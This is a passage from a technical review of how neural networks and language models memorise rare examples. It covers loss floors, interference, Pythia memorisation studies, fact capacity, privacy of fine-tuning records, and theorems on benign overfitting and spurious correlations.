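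The inserted examples ranged in frequency from 0.8% of all tokens down to one example in every ten batches. In a run of 50,000 batches, each training pair appears about ten times at one example per batch and about once at one example in every ten batches.

The larger models learned the comparison task at frequencies where the smaller ones did not. In modular addition, only the larger models that saw the examples more often went on to solve the test pairs. Models also learned the comparison task and two arithmetic patterns that occur naturally in the text, learning the more frequent ones first.

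The effect of model size depended on how often the comparison task appeared. At 10 to 100 examples per batch, models of all sizes had about the same loss on the task once they had reached the same general language-modelling loss, though larger models got there sooner. The small models can therefore represent the task. At one example per batch, the smaller models first followed the path of the larger ones, then diverged from it one after another, and their loss on the task levelled off at different values. Larger models also had a lower loss on the task for the same amount of computation.

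Spacing also affected the loss here. Inserting 100 examples every 100 batches gave a higher loss than inserting one in every batch, although the total number of examples was the same.

Huang and colleagues also looked for interference in the gradients of the first feed-forward layer, which affects the comparison task most. They computed the direction in which the weights should move to improve on the task and compared it with the gradient from the rest of the text. A cosine similarity near 0 means that updates from ordinary text have little effect on the task. The similarity was 0.0001 ± 0.02 in the 1B model and 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20M model.

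The average for the 20M model is positive, which would mean that ordinary text slightly helps the task rather than steadily pushing against it. The spread is more informative because it means that each batch of text moves the task's weights by a different amount. Some of the difference in spread between the models follows from size alone, because random vectors overlap more when they have fewer coordinates. Each unit in this layer has 192 inputs in the 20M model and 2,048 in the 1B model, so chance would make the spread about 3.3 times as large in the smaller model. The measured ratio is 4.5. Huang and colleagues likewise attribute the high similarity in the 20M model to random collisions.

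These runs show that small models learn rare tasks worse within 50,000 steps, but the models might still learn them with more training. The million-step check covers only the regression networks. Huang and colleagues did not train the OLMo models far beyond the usual length, and note that they did not test larger models either.

### How far the linear model carries over

In the regression model, no two tasks share a feature. If two tasks did, the feature's utilities for each would add up. For example, if the rare task's strongest feature were also the common task's fourth strongest, its utility would be $0.0594 + 0.05 = 0.109$, the third highest, and even a network of width 3 would learn it. Rare tasks in language probably share much with common ones, as in Laurent and colleagues' experiment, where a network learned from common sentences which words are interchangeable. The floor should then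 be lowest for rare tasks that reuse common skills and highest for those that need something common tasks don't use, such as the name of an obscure person.

The linear model also needs one unit of width for each feature, whereas the trained transformers above stored 49,920 facts at a width of 19. Nonlinear networks can represent many more features than they have dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions, though the features then interfere with each other somewhat. A real transformer is therefore unlikely to have a sharp cut-off like the one between widths 4 and 5. The ranking by frequency and strength may still hold, with the lowest-ranked features stored badly instead of not at all, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

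The regression model's targets contain no noise, so a large enough network ends up with no gradient from the common tasks. Ordinary text is never fully predictable. Even a model that has learned the exact probabilities gets some gradient from a batch of common text, because the words that occur differ from batch to batch. Interference in a language model should therefore shrink with size but not vanish, and a smaller step size late in training would reduce it further.

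The results also concern rare tasks, not single rare examples. A network that sees new inputs at every step can lower its loss only by learning the task's rule. Fitting a fact that appears once means storing that one example. This may take far less capacity than learning a new skill, but the model has only one chance to do it.

Limited capacity can cause a floor only if the model is too small for the whole mixture. In the regression model, the floor vanishes at width 12, where every feature fits. If an overparameterised network still leaves some examples unfitted, as Boursier and Flammarion's does, the cause must be something else. Large language models, however, are too small for their whole mixture. At 2.2 bits each, the 4.7 billion parameters of the largest OLMo model would hold about 10 billion bits, and it trained on 210 billion tokens. That is about 0.05 bits per token, so the model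 could not have stored all of its training text unless the text was extraordinarily repetitive.

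## What do language models trained on real text memorise?

During pretraining, a language model processes most passages only once or a few times, and it lacks the capacity to store most of them. Researchers therefore ask which passages and facts it memorises.

The training loss does not show what a model has memorised. A context of several hundred tokens almost never occurs twice, so conflicting labels put almost no lower bound on the loss, and a large enough model could bring it close to zero by storing the corpus. A smaller model can only learn how likely each continuation is, and much of its remaining loss comes from the unpredictability of language. If a random phone number occurs once in the corpus, a model that has not stored it will have a loss of about 2.3 per digit ($\log 10$), however well it has learned English.

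Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can Language Models Memorize?*, separate the information a model holds about its training set from what it has learned about the process that generates the data. When the data had no general patterns to learn, GPT-style models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. On real text, the models memorised until they reached their capacity, then learned general patterns instead. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, put the capacity for facts at 2 bits per parameter, close to the 2.0 to 2.2 bits that trained one-layer transformers reached.

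The loss on real text can be high because the text is unpredictable or because the model lacks knowledge. Most studies therefore measure verbatim recall, accuracy on factual questions, or the gap between a model and one that never saw the passage.

### Passages that a model can recite

Pythia is a family of open language models whose makers released the training data and many checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, 2026) used six of these models, with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They count a passage as memorised if the finished model, given 32 tokens of it and always picking the most likely next token, produces the next 32 exactly. This differs from Feldman's definition, because a model might continue a formulaic passage correctly without having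 trained on it.

The study uses a distinction from *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024). Recited passages, such as Bible verses and software licences, have more than five copies in the training data, and recollected passages have five or fewer. For each model, Eichin and colleagues sampled 32 passages of each kind. As controls, they also sampled 32 duplicated and 32 rare passages that the model cannot reproduce.

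Each training step subtracts several pieces from the weights: one for each passage in the batch, one for momentum and one for weight decay. The resulting change in the loss on a passage $x$ splits exactly into

$$\Delta\ell(x) = -\sum_{\rho}\|\Phi(x)\|\;\|u^{\rho}\|\;\cos\big(\Phi(x),u^{\rho}\big)$$

where $u^\rho$ is one of these pieces and $\Phi(x)$ is the gradient of the loss on $x$, averaged along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones. The first factor is how sensitive the loss on $x$ is to changes in the weights, the second is how large the piece is, and the third is how well the two line up. A positive cosine lowers the loss on $x$ and a negative one raises it.

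The first two factors followed similar trends in all four groups. The groups differed mainly in alignment, as these approximate figures for the billion-parameter model show.

| Passages | Alignment with the passage's own update | Alignment with updates from other text |
|---|---|---|
| Recited | 0.3 to 0.4 | Negative from step 256, and falling until the end |
| Recollected | 0.25 | Around zero |
| Controls | 0.18 | Around zero |

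The first column would be 1 for every passage under plain gradient descent with tiny steps, because each passage's update would point along its own gradient. Adam's rescaling turns the update away from the gradient, and the differences in that column reflect how far it turns the update for each passage.

Eichin and colleagues interpret the second column as forgetting. Weight decay and updates from other text, the latter mostly through the lowest layers, keep raising the loss on recited passages, and each new copy of a passage lowers it again. The loss on recollected passages isn't steadily raised in this way, so a few copies are enough. Larger models forget less, which fits the finding by Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues that common data undoes less of what a wider network has learned.

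Part of this contrast follows from how they chose the passages. They started from passages the finished model can reproduce, so a passage with few copies could be included only if the rest of training did not erase it. The rare controls had an alignment near zero with other text, so this measure provides no evidence that interference kept the model from learning them.

The loss on recited passages diverged from the loss on the controls by step 256, and the loss on recollected passages did so by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. By step 10,000, the model's top prediction was correct for more than 80% of the tokens in the memorised passages, almost twice the share for the controls. Eichin and colleagues conclude that much memorisation happens early in training.

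This conclusion is doubtful for rare passages. By step 1,000 the model has seen about 1% of the corpus, so a passage with five copies has about a 5% chance of having appeared. The model cannot have stored most of the recollected passages by then. These passages are probably easier to predict from other text than the controls are, perhaps because the corpus contains near-copies that a count of exact copies misses.

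*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* found that passages with low perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) are far more likely to be memorised, and that perplexity predicts memorisation well mainly for passages with few copies. Part of this correlation is expected, since a model that can recite a passage will also give it a low loss. But if the rare passages that models recall are mostly predictable, they are not the atypical singletons in Feldman's argument.

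Recall also seems to depend on components that the memorised passages share. In the model with a billion parameters, setting about two in every 100,000 weights to zero, chosen by their influence on the memorised passages, removed all verbatim recall and raised the loss on the controls by less than 0.1. Disabling a single attention head in the first layer left only 6 of the 64 memorised passages intact, but raised the loss on the controls by about 0.25. The same search found no such head in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more.

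The decomposition is exact for a known update, but the Pythia checkpoints do not include Adam's running averages. Eichin and colleagues therefore simulated one update at each checkpoint, estimated the average gradient sizes from other text and left out momentum. They also could not reproduce 10 to 20% of the passages that an earlier study had listed as memorised, probably because of small numerical differences, so exact recall is a fragile test of memorisation. The study provides little evidence about loss floors. The loss on the controls flattened at around step 5,000, but the remaining loss comes from both unpredictable text and text that the model could have stored.

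### Storing more facts by training on fewer

If a model cannot store all the facts in its training data, removing some of them can increase the number it gets right. *Cram Less to Fit More* (Ye, Feldman and Talwar, 2026) shows that whenever the facts in the training data contain more information than the model can hold, its accuracy on facts falls below the limit set by its capacity.

Suppose a model has room for 10,000 bits, and each fact has 1,024 equally likely answers, so storing it takes 10 bits. If the training data contains 2,000 facts, the model can store 1,000 of them completely and guess the rest, which gives a loss of 0 on half of the facts and 6.93 on the other half. It can also store 5 bits of every fact, which narrows each answer to 32 candidates and gives a loss of $\log 32 = 3.47$ on all of them. Accuracy is about 50% in the first case and 3% in the second, but the average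 loss is 3.47 in both, so the loss does not favour the first solution. If the training data contains only 1,000 of the facts, the model has to store all of them completely to reach the lowest loss.

In this example, unequal frequencies would break the tie, because storing the most common facts completely would give the lowest average loss. But Ye and colleagues find that a skewed distribution, such as a power law, makes the shortfall worse. This suggests training does not reach the optimum when some facts are much more common than others.

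Their remedy selects data using only the training loss. It drops facts the model is not managing to learn and gives more weight to rarer facts it can learn, leaving fewer facts with more even frequencies. On partly synthetic data, this raised accuracy to the capacity limit. They also trained GPT2-Small (110 million parameters) from scratch on Wikipedia text with annotated facts. With the selected data, it memorised 1.3 times as many entity facts as with standard training, matching a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on all the data.

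In that comparison, the larger model has about twelve times as many parameters but learned only about 1.3 times as many of these facts from the full data. If capacity were the only limit, the gap should have been much larger. The larger model may have used its extra capacity for other aspects of the text, or it may have needed more passes over the data to learn the rare facts.

Feldman's long-tail theorem assumes that fitting one singleton does not stop the model from fitting another. When capacity is limited, its formula favours the facts most likely to come up again, and the pruning deliberately leaves the others unfitted. The study bears directly on the permanent loss floor of a model too small for its facts, but its main results are accuracies, which do not measure how high the loss stays on the facts the model fails to learn.

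*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports a sharper effect when invented biographies make up a small part of the training data. Below a critical share, the model memorised almost nothing about them even with extensive training. Above that share, it quickly memorised many more biographies. The explanation is similar to the ranking of features by utility, except that the best division of model capacity between datasets can jump when the biographies' share of the data changes slightly.

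### Wrong labels and small classes in BERT

When a pretrained model is fine-tuned on a few thousand examples, it again has more parameters than training data. In *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021) trained BERT to find names in news text and label them as people, places, organisations or other entities. They scrambled up to half of the training labels and tracked the mislabelled examples separately.

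BERT's performance on the training and validation data first rose quickly and then stayed level for several passes through the data. During this plateau, it classified the mislabelled words correctly. With 30% of the labels scrambled, its validation performance was only 0.9% lower than with clean labels. After the plateau, BERT began to memorise the wrong labels, and its validation performance fell.

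During the plateau, the mislabelled examples had high enough loss that clustering examples by training loss identified them with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) above 90%. This high loss was temporary, so it does not show that the loss had a permanent floor. The plateau depended on pretraining, since the same network with random starting weights did not have one. A pretrained image network started memorising wrong labels immediately.

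Tänzer and colleagues then removed most of the sentences that contained one of the entity types. BERT needed at least 25 examples of the class before it started to predict it on validation data, and its performance levelled off at around 100. On a biomedical dataset, it needed almost 50 examples to start. Yet its performance on the training examples of the small class stayed about as high as before. BERT therefore fitted the rare examples, but what it learned did not carry over to new members of the class, so the coupling, in Feldman's sense, was weak.

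### Rare records in a fine-tuning set

Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, studied how fine-tuned models come to store private details. They split each dataset at random into two halves, trained a model on each half in the same way, and compared the log-probabilities the two models gave to a detail from one half. The excess log-probability from the model that saw the detail measures what that model learned from the record itself. This measure is similar to Feldman's memorisation score but needs only two training runs. Its expected average over all training tokens equals the test loss minus the training loss.

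Ustaomeroglu and colleagues ran an experiment with 2,000 files on invented job applicants. In most of the examples, the model has to give contact details that appear in the file. In a few, it has to give the applicant's favourite number, a random four-digit number that is not in the file, so the model can only learn it by memorising it. The researchers varied the share of these memorisation examples from 1% to 10%, and also trained on the same few examples alone. They used Pythia models with 70 and 160 million parameters and stopped each run when the validation loss was lowest.

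When there were only 20 favourite numbers (1%), the models memorised them far better inside the mixture than alone. The ratio of the trained model's probability to its reference's was 66 times as high in the mixture as alone for the smaller model, and 15 times as high for the larger one. At 5% and 10%, the mixture made no difference. The results at 1% varied widely, with ratios of 99, 2,459 and 8,671 in three runs of the smaller model.

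The difference comes mostly from when training stopped. With the 20 examples alone, validation loss was lowest after one pass, because there was nothing general to learn. In the mixture, the model kept getting better at finding contact details for about ten passes, so it saw the 20 numbers about ten times. Early stopping on validation loss therefore protects rare records least, because the more common examples determine when training stops.

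Another mixture combined 20 medical cases with 2,000 applicant files, and the model had to link a patient's identifier to a diagnosis. The probability ratio was 4,417, compared with 5.1 when the model trained on the medical cases alone. Training lasted 24 passes on the mixture and 4 to 8 on the cases alone. When the majority's task was impossible to learn, training stopped after 3 or 4 passes and the model memorised almost nothing about the minority. These results come from single runs, and the effect disappeared in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, which learned the majority's task in one or two passes.

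This seems to contradict the OLMo experiments, where common text interfered with learning rare tasks, and the critical share for invented biographies. But 20 short answers use almost none of the capacity of a network with 70 million parameters, and the network sees them again on every pass through the data, whereas capacity and repetition are both scarce in pretraining.

Whether a model memorises a label also depends on whether it can work the label out. In a variant of the applicant files, the label was a number computed from details in the file by a hidden rule, which came in five levels of difficulty. The models learned the easiest rule and memorised almost nothing about the individual labels. They never learned the harder rules and instead memorised the labels as training continued, as we would expect from the long-tail argument.

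### More passes and larger steps

Memorisation kept growing after the validation loss reached its minimum, then levelled off after roughly ten times as many passes through the training data. Across 35 settings of the applicant task, the probability ratio on the memorised answers averaged 2.6 at the validation minimum and 112 after longer training.

Memorisation depended on step size as well as the number of passes, with larger steps leading to more of it. On the medical mixture, a run with a low step size was still at chance after 129 passes, while the standard run reached its ratio of 4,417 in 24. Larger steps also move the weights further in each pass, so Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared runs at the same training loss. They scored memorisation by how well training records could be told apart from new ones, from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfectly). On the medical cases, when the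 score used the model's own probability, the gap between the smallest and largest step sizes was still 0.3 to 0.4 even after every run had reached zero training loss. When the score was measured against a reference model trained with the same step size, the gap was only about 0.1 or less.

Models with equal loss may have fitted the examples in different ways. In training, the prompt contains both the case and the patient's identifier, and the model can predict the diagnosis from either. The memorisation test removes the case. Larger steps may therefore lead the model to rely more on the identifier.

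Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that a larger step stores more of an example before updates from other examples erase it, but they have not tested this. In a related run, the model took one step for each medical case instead of averaging over a batch of 16. It memorised as much in one pass as in 70 passes of ordinary training at the same step size.

Their runs on 3,268 student essays are the closest test of whether the training loss has a floor. The loss stayed above 0.1 after 60 passes, and with the smallest step size it only fell to about 1.5. Conflicting labels explain little of this. A model that had stored every essay would only need to identify which one it was reading, so its total loss would be at most $\log 3268 = 8.1$ per essay, or 0.016 per token if an essay has 500 tokens. Limited capacity is also an unlikely cause. At that length, the essays contain about 9 million bits at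 the untrained model's loss of 3.9 per token, while 70 million parameters at 3.6 bits each could hold about 250 million. Slow progress is the most likely cause because the loss depended so heavily on the step size, but 60 passes are too few to rule out a floor.

The method that gives the paper its name deliberately puts a floor under the loss. It adds a penalty to the loss on each token that the model predicts better than its reference model does. At a penalty weight of 1, the gradient from such a token disappears, so training on it does not directly push its loss further below that of a model that never saw the record. On the mixture with 1% favourite numbers, the penalty brought memorisation close to the level of an untrained model, and the loss on new examples rose by only a few thousandths.

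### Rare ways of solving a problem

Rare examples can also be uncommon methods for solving common problems. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of teaching a pretrained model mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce worked solutions, while reinforcement learning rewards it for producing correct answers. On reasoning tasks outside mathematics, the model did worse after fine-tuning on one solution per problem than after reinforcement learning. The two methods did about equally well when fine-tuning used as many solutions as reinforcement learning, about 138,000.

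To find out what the extra solutions added, the researchers had another language model label the methods in training sets with one, two, four and eight solutions per problem. It found 138 methods, whose frequencies had a long-tailed distribution. In larger sets, more of the rarest fifth of the methods appeared at least 100 times. Models trained on the larger sets also used these rare methods more often on general reasoning tests and solved more questions with them.

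This fits the long-tail argument, but a larger set also contains more examples of everything else, so the rare methods may not have caused the improvement. A method that occurs 100 times is also much more common than a singleton. The study measures accuracy on new tasks, not the loss on the rare solutions, so it does not show whether the models fitted them.

Its theorem concerns a single softmax attention layer with a fixed output layer. Each question has $K$ cues, each leading to its own correct answer. A share $p_k$ of the training solutions to the question use cue $k$. One cue's share stays constant as $K$ grows, and the other shares shrink towards zero. Training is one large gradient step from zero attention weights.

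After this step, the probability of a wrong answer on ordinary prompts is at most $\log K/K$. On test prompts that contain only one of the cues, the error probability is of order $K^{-3}$ if that cue has a share of at least $1/\log K$. If its share is at most $1/K$, the model gives the correct answer a probability of at most one half. The model can do well on ordinary prompts by using the common cue, so its failure on rare cues appears only when the common one is missing. Reinforcement learning learns all the cues because it counts all correct answers equally.

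A rough calculation explains where the thresholds come from. The step raises the attention score of cue $k$ by an amount of order $p_k \log K$. The increase is of order 1 when the share $p_k$ is $1/\log K$ and close to zero when it is $1/K$.

With $K = 100$, the two thresholds are 0.22 and 0.01. Since the shares add up to 1, at most four of the 100 cues can reach 0.22, so the positive half of the theorem covers very little of the tail. The theorem does not depend on the size of the training set, because it averages over the whole data distribution, and a larger sample does not change a method's true share. It also does not show that the layer can never learn the rare cues. More steps might teach it them, as they do in the in-context regression model of Huang, Cheng and Liang, which eventually learns every rare feature.

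## When does leaving examples unfitted help, and when does it hurt?

Feldman's theorem seems to conflict with the theorems on attention and ReLU networks. In Feldman's model, each singleton that a learner leaves unfitted adds $\tau_1$, the expected frequency of its group, to the error on new data. But Sakamoto and Sato proved that an attention layer can leave every mislabelled example unfitted and still classify new inputs almost perfectly. Boursier and Flammarion's networks also predicted new data much worse when they fitted a small training set completely than when they passed the optimisation threshold and settled near the least-squares solution.

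The theorems are compatible, because they make different assumptions about how much the rest of the data reveals about each example.

### What the other examples reveal

Suppose each label is a number, equal to a true value plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$. For one example, the rest of the data predicts the true value with an error of variance $v$. If both errors are Gaussian, the best estimate is a weighted average of that prediction and the recorded label, and the label's weight is

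$$w = \frac{v}{v+\sigma^2}$$

A weight of 1 fits the label exactly, and a weight of 0 ignores it.

In Feldman's model, a singleton's label is the only evidence about its group, so $v$ is large. With $v = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, the label gets a weight of 0.99. In Boursier and Flammarion's problem, all the targets come from one linear function, and 3,000 examples are plenty to determine its five coefficients. The weight is the example's leverage, which averages 5/3,000, or about 0.0017, so any single label has almost no effect on the best prediction. Similarly, each class in Sakamoto and Sato's model has one signal, which appears in about half the examples, so the other examples show that a flipped label is wrong.

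The attention and ReLU theorems assume there are no rare groups, so a network loses nothing by ignoring labels that disagree with the common rule. In Feldman's model, however, one point's label gives little information about another's, so no common rule could replace a missing label.

The theorems also differ on whether fitting one example changes the predictions on others. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) show this in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* with a small regression problem. The target depends on one input coordinate, the labels are noisy, and the other coordinates are random numbers that differ between examples. They trained each model to a loss below $10^{-6}$, so every model fitted the noise.

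When the random coordinates were all zero, the model could fit the noise only by bending its curve wildly, and it predicted new inputs badly. When their standard deviation was $10^{-4}$, the model learned the true curve and stored the noise in the random coordinates, as narrow spikes at the training points. At $10^{-3}$, the random coordinates were so useful for fitting that the model only partly learned the true curve. Whether the same amount of label noise hurt predictions therefore depended on where the model could store it.

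Apparent noise may also carry information about the class. In *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Xu and Chen, 2025), each input consists of a class signal and a random patch, and the random patches of different classes vary in different directions. A two-layer network reaches any target training loss. Even if the signal is weak, the network can classify some new inputs using what it memorised about the random patches. This works when random patches from the same class overlap much more than those from different classes. If the patches vary in the same way in every class, they contain no information about the class, and memorising them doesn't help.

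Xu and Chen call these new inputs long-tailed, but they define them as inputs whose random patch already produces a strong response in the units for the correct class, not as rare inputs. This makes a low error on them less surprising. Their bound on that error also gets worse as other classes grow, which might explain why removing data from a majority group sometimes helps a minority.

### The thresholds in linear regression

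*Is Memorization Helpful or Harmful?* (Cheng and Barber, 2026) proves when the best predictor must fit noisy labels closely and when it must leave them unfitted. It extends an earlier result for Gaussian priors from *Memorize to Generalize* (Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi, 2022).

The model is linear regression with at least as many coefficients as examples. The $n$ labels are $y = X\theta$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, where $X$ lists the inputs and the coefficients $\theta$ are drawn from a known probability distribution, the prior. The training error is the mean squared difference between the predictions and the noisy labels. It is 0 for a predictor that interpolates the labels and $\sigma^2$ for one that outputs the noiseless values $X\theta$.

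The best predictor averages over all coefficient vectors, weighted by how probable they are given the data. Cheng and Barber show that any predictor with a different training error predicts new data worse, so what matters is how large the best predictor's training error is. Two properties of the prior limit it:

$$\frac{\sigma^4}{V+\sigma^2} \;\leq\; \text{best training error} \;\leq\; \frac{\sigma^4}{1/J+\sigma^2}$$

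$V$ is the average variance of the true values $X\theta$. $J$ is their Fisher information per example, the average squared slope of the logarithm of their probability density. $J$ is large when the prior has narrow peaks or ridges. $V$ is at least $1/J$, and equals it only if the true values are independent Gaussians with the same variance.

These bounds give two thresholds for the noise.

- If $\sigma^2 \leq 1/J$, any predictor with a training error above $J\sigma^4$ is worse than the best one. When the noise is far below this threshold, good prediction requires near-interpolation.
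- If $\sigma^2 \geq V$, any predictor with a training error below $\sigma^2 - V$ is worse than the best one. When the noise is far above this threshold, the training error has to stay close to the noise level.

If $V = 1/J = 1$, the best training error is exactly $\sigma^4/(1+\sigma^2)$, as the weighted average above gives for $v = 1$. This is about 1% of the noise variance at $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, half at $\sigma^2 = 1$, which is on both thresholds, and about 99% at $\sigma^2 = 100$, so the change between regimes is gradual.

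The theorem also gives a lower bound on the excess error of a predictor whose training error differs from the best predictor's, and this bound can be small. Suppose there are twice as many coefficients as examples, the prior is an unstructured Gaussian with $V = 1$ and $1/J = 0.5$, and $\sigma^2 = 0.01$. A predictor that leaves all the noise unfitted has a training error of 0.01 and an excess error of at least 0.0013. Even the best predictor has an error above 0.5, because $n$ examples give no information about half of the $2n$ directions in the coefficient space. The excess could be larger than the bound, but the theorem doesn't show that it is.

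Structure in the prior lowers the memorisation threshold. Suppose there are again $2n$ coefficients, and 99% of the prior variance lies in a known subspace with a tenth as many dimensions as examples. Then $1/J$ falls to about 0.0056 while $V$ stays at 1, so the theorem requires memorising only if the noise variance is below about 0.0056. The threshold falls similarly if only a few coefficients are large, even when the learner doesn't know which ones.

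If the coefficients lie exactly in a subspace of $r < n$ dimensions and the noise is low, the best training error is close to $\sigma^2(1-r/n)$. Boursier and Flammarion's networks stop at a training loss of the same form, with $r = 2d$ because they fit $d$ coefficients on each half of the data. This training error is nearly ideal for the task.

The theorem doesn't cover the range between $1/J$ and $V$, where the best predictor's training error can vary irregularly. Suppose each true value is very close to either $+1$ or $-1$. With a noise variance of 0.1, it is usually clear from the label which of the two it is, and the best predictor ignores the rest of the label, so its training error is close to $\sigma^2$. With a noise variance of 1, it is less clear, so the best prediction partly follows the label, and the training error is only about $0.55\sigma^2$. With much more noise, the training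 error approaches $\sigma^2$ again.

Cheng and Barber assume a learner that knows the prior and can compute the best predictor, so their result does not cover gradient descent. The result also concerns the average training error. A dataset with a dense centre and a long tail would need a low weight on some labels and a high weight on others, and an average near the noise level could hide unfitted singletons.

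### When memorising hides a wrong rule

In the attention and ReLU theorems, the dominant pattern is the correct rule. In other datasets, it can be a spurious correlation, where a feature matches the label on most training examples but doesn't determine it. For example, if most photographs of cows show grass and most photographs of camels show sand, a network can classify them by the background. That rule gives the wrong label for the minority of photographs that show cows on sand or camels on grass.

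Bayat and colleagues study this with a linear classifier. Each input has a core feature that determines the label $y = \pm 1$, a spurious feature that reflects an attribute $a = \pm 1$, and $d$ coordinates of random noise with standard deviation $\sigma_\epsilon$. The attribute $a$ equals $y$ with a fixed probability above 0.501 in the training data and half the time in the test data. A factor $\gamma$ makes the spurious feature larger than the core feature, so gradient descent learns the spurious feature faster.

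Their theorem covers training with a very weak penalty on large weights as the number of examples $n$ grows. In both of its cases, the classifier fits the whole training set.

- If the noise coordinates vanish, the classifier ends up using only the core feature and classifies new inputs correctly.
- If $\sigma_\epsilon$ stays above zero, $d$ is much larger than $\log n$, and $\gamma$ is much larger than $\sigma_\epsilon\sqrt{d/m}$, where $m$ is the number of majority examples, the classifier predicts $a$ on new inputs. It gets every new minority input wrong.

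Their simulation used $\gamma = 5$ and a training set in which 90% of the examples followed the spurious feature. Without noise coordinates, the model learned the spurious feature first. Only the minority examples then had a high loss, and the model could reduce it only by shifting to the core feature. With noise coordinates, the model fitted the minority examples through their individual noise, so the training loss went to zero and nothing pushed the model towards the core feature.

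A rough calculation shows why gradient descent memorises the minority examples instead of using the core feature. On linearly separable data, it tends towards the smallest weights that classify every training example with a margin of 1. Using the core feature alone takes a weight of 1. Using the spurious feature takes a weight of $1/5$, or 0.04 when squared, but it gives each minority example an output of $-1$ instead of the required $+1$. With 10,000 noise coordinates and $\sigma_\epsilon = 1$, correcting one such example through its own noise adds $4/10{,}000$ to the squared weights. For 100 minority examples, the total is $0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08$, compared with 1 for the core feature. For 10,000, the correction alone would add 4, so using the core feature would give smaller squared weights.

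The second case needs more noise coordinates than the theorem states. If $n$ is much larger than $d$, a linear classifier has nearly the same accuracy on its training set as on new inputs from the same source, so it can't reach 100% training accuracy while relying on a feature that is right only 90% of the time. The result is plausible only if $d$ is at least roughly proportional to $n$, as it is in the calculation above.

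Stopping training before the network fits the minority examples doesn't solve the problem, because the network still relies on the background. The minority examples have to keep a high loss until the network learns to recognise the animal. If the network instead memorises a camel on grass by its individual pixels, that example has, in Feldman's terms, a coupling close to zero with other camels on grass, so fitting it barely helps the network classify them.

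### Remedies for spurious correlations

Bayat and colleagues propose memorisation-aware training, which keeps the loss on atypical examples high. For each training example, a separate network that did not train on it gives a probability to each label, and the method adds the logarithms of these probabilities to the main model's scores during training. Suppose there are two labels, and the separate network gives the correct one a probability of 0.05 because it relied on the background. The correct label's score then starts 2.9 below the other's. On a majority example, where the probability might be 0.95, the correct label starts 2.9 ahead, so the main model has little left to learn. Because the added scores already include the background's contribution, the main model gains little by learning it again.

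They compared this with ordinary training on two image datasets, using a pretrained ResNet-50, and two text datasets, using pretrained BERT. The figures are accuracies (%) on the worst-performing group of test examples. Only GroupDRO, which minimises the loss of the worst group, was given the true group labels.

| Dataset | Label and spurious feature | Ordinary training | Memorisation-aware | GroupDRO |
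|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Bird type, background | 66.4 | 88.1 | 86.5 |
| CelebA | Blond hair, gender | 54.3 | 89.9 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, negation words | 67.9 | 73.0 | 73.4 |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment, groups in the dataset | 67.2 | 68.1 | 73.8 |

The gains are large on images and small on text. On Waterbirds, ordinary training produced higher estimated memorisation scores for the minority groups than for the majority groups. The new method lowered the scores overall and made them similar across groups, which supports the proposed mechanism.

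Two papers from 2026 instead use signs of memorisation to choose the training data. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) train a network mostly on the examples that are easiest for it, which makes it rely on the spurious feature. They then train a second network with the first one's log-probabilities added to its scores. An example's average loss over training in the first and second networks shows how hard its spurious and core features are to learn, respectively. They use these two averages to pick 10% of the data, then train an ordinary network on it.

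On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 81.2% to 91.9%, but average accuracy fell from 98.0% to 92.8%. On a dataset of coloured digits, worst-group accuracy rose from 56.6% to 83.4%. A random 10% of Waterbirds gave a worst-group accuracy of 62.2%, while a random 10% with equal numbers from each group gave 92.7%. Most of the benefit on Waterbirds could therefore come from balancing the groups, which the scores do without group labels.

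Fazla and Hashemi also prove that if the spurious feature is strong enough, the expected output on minority examples has the wrong sign, which corresponds to a loss above $\log 2$, but only for an initial period. If 95% of the data follows the spurious feature, that feature has to be at least about 1.1 times as strong as the core feature. The proof assumes that the weights stay close to their starting values.

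*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) looks for memorised examples after training has finished, so it doesn't require choosing an early stopping point. Rebalancing the data using its results raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using true group labels. The three papers report worst-group accuracies between 57.3% and 81.2% for ordinary training on Waterbirds, so their gains are not directly comparable.

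These methods are harder to use when data is scarce. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared several corrections for image classifiers on small datasets with very strong spurious correlations in both the training and validation data. Many methods needed group labels, and an automated tool for finding the groups worked poorly when minorities were very small. Choosing settings also became unreliable because the validation set had so few minority examples. The most consistent method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, adds training images altered to break the correlation, which gives the network evidence about the minority that the original data lacked.

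### Flipping labels during training

A network can also memorise too much when the dominant pattern is correct but weak. Huang, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization in the Low SNR Regime?* that randomly flipping labels during training can prevent this. The labels in their dataset are all correct, but at each step the algorithm flips each one with probability $p$, independently of earlier steps, and computes the gradient using the resulting labels.

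The model is a two-layer convolutional network with squared ReLU units. Each input has one patch with the class signal and another with random noise. The theorem requires $d$ to be well above $n^2$ and the SNR to be at most order $1/\sqrt{n}$, so $\text{SNR}^2$ is below the same $1/n$ boundary as in the attention theorems.

Ordinary gradient descent reduces the training loss to any target, but the test error is at least 0.24. With label flipping, at some step the test error is at most $2e^{-Cd/n^2}$ for some constant $C$, while the training loss is still of constant size.

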